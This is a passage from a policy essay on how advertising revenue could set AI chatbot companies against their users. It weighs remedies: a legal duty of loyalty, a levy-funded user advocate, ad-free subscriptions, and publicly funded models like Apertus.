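The conflict between users and owners may be harder to resolve. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized a similar proposal for social media companies, noting that corporate directors already owe duties to their shareholders. If a company earns its money by influencing users, its directors would owe conflicting duties to users and shareholders. A law could put users first, but Khan and Pozen doubted that this would change much unless the law also restricted the business model.

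Enforcement also brings back Olson's problem, because few travelers would sue over a $50 loss. A duty of loyalty would need either damages large enough to make collective lawsuits worthwhile or a public agency to enforce it, and that agency could itself be captured.

### Representing users and replacing advertisers

Users could have an organized representative, like the consumer advocates in electricity cases. The advocate could see test results before a release, commission audits, and object in public. Funding the advocate through a levy would solve the free-rider problem. One percent of OpenAI's ad revenue, at August's rate, would raise $10 million a year, or less than a cent for each weekly user.

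Meta's Oversight Board is the nearest precedent at a technology company. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust to fund the board, so that the company would not pay the board's members directly. The board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but its policy recommendations are not binding. An advocate for chatbot users would have a harder job, because a chatbot's biased recommendation is less visible than a deleted post. Users may also disagree about politics, privacy and how blunt the chatbot should be, whereas households facing a rate increase want roughly the same thing. Representation is therefore most promising on narrow questions where users agree, such as secret sponsorship.

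The most direct remedy is to replace the advertisers' money. OpenAI promises always to offer a paid plan without ads, but Desai and Riedl cite a report that only 2 percent of American households subscribe to a generative AI service, compared with 25 percent for streaming. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights links OpenAI's later change of course to internal projections of a $14 billion loss.

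Governments, rather than advertisers, could pay for AI models. In 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the national supercomputing center, released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and inspect. A publicly funded model doesn't depend on advertisers, but it does depend on a government, which may care how the model describes government policy. It also has to be good enough that people choose it over commercial rivals. Otherwise most people will still use free models funded by advertisers.
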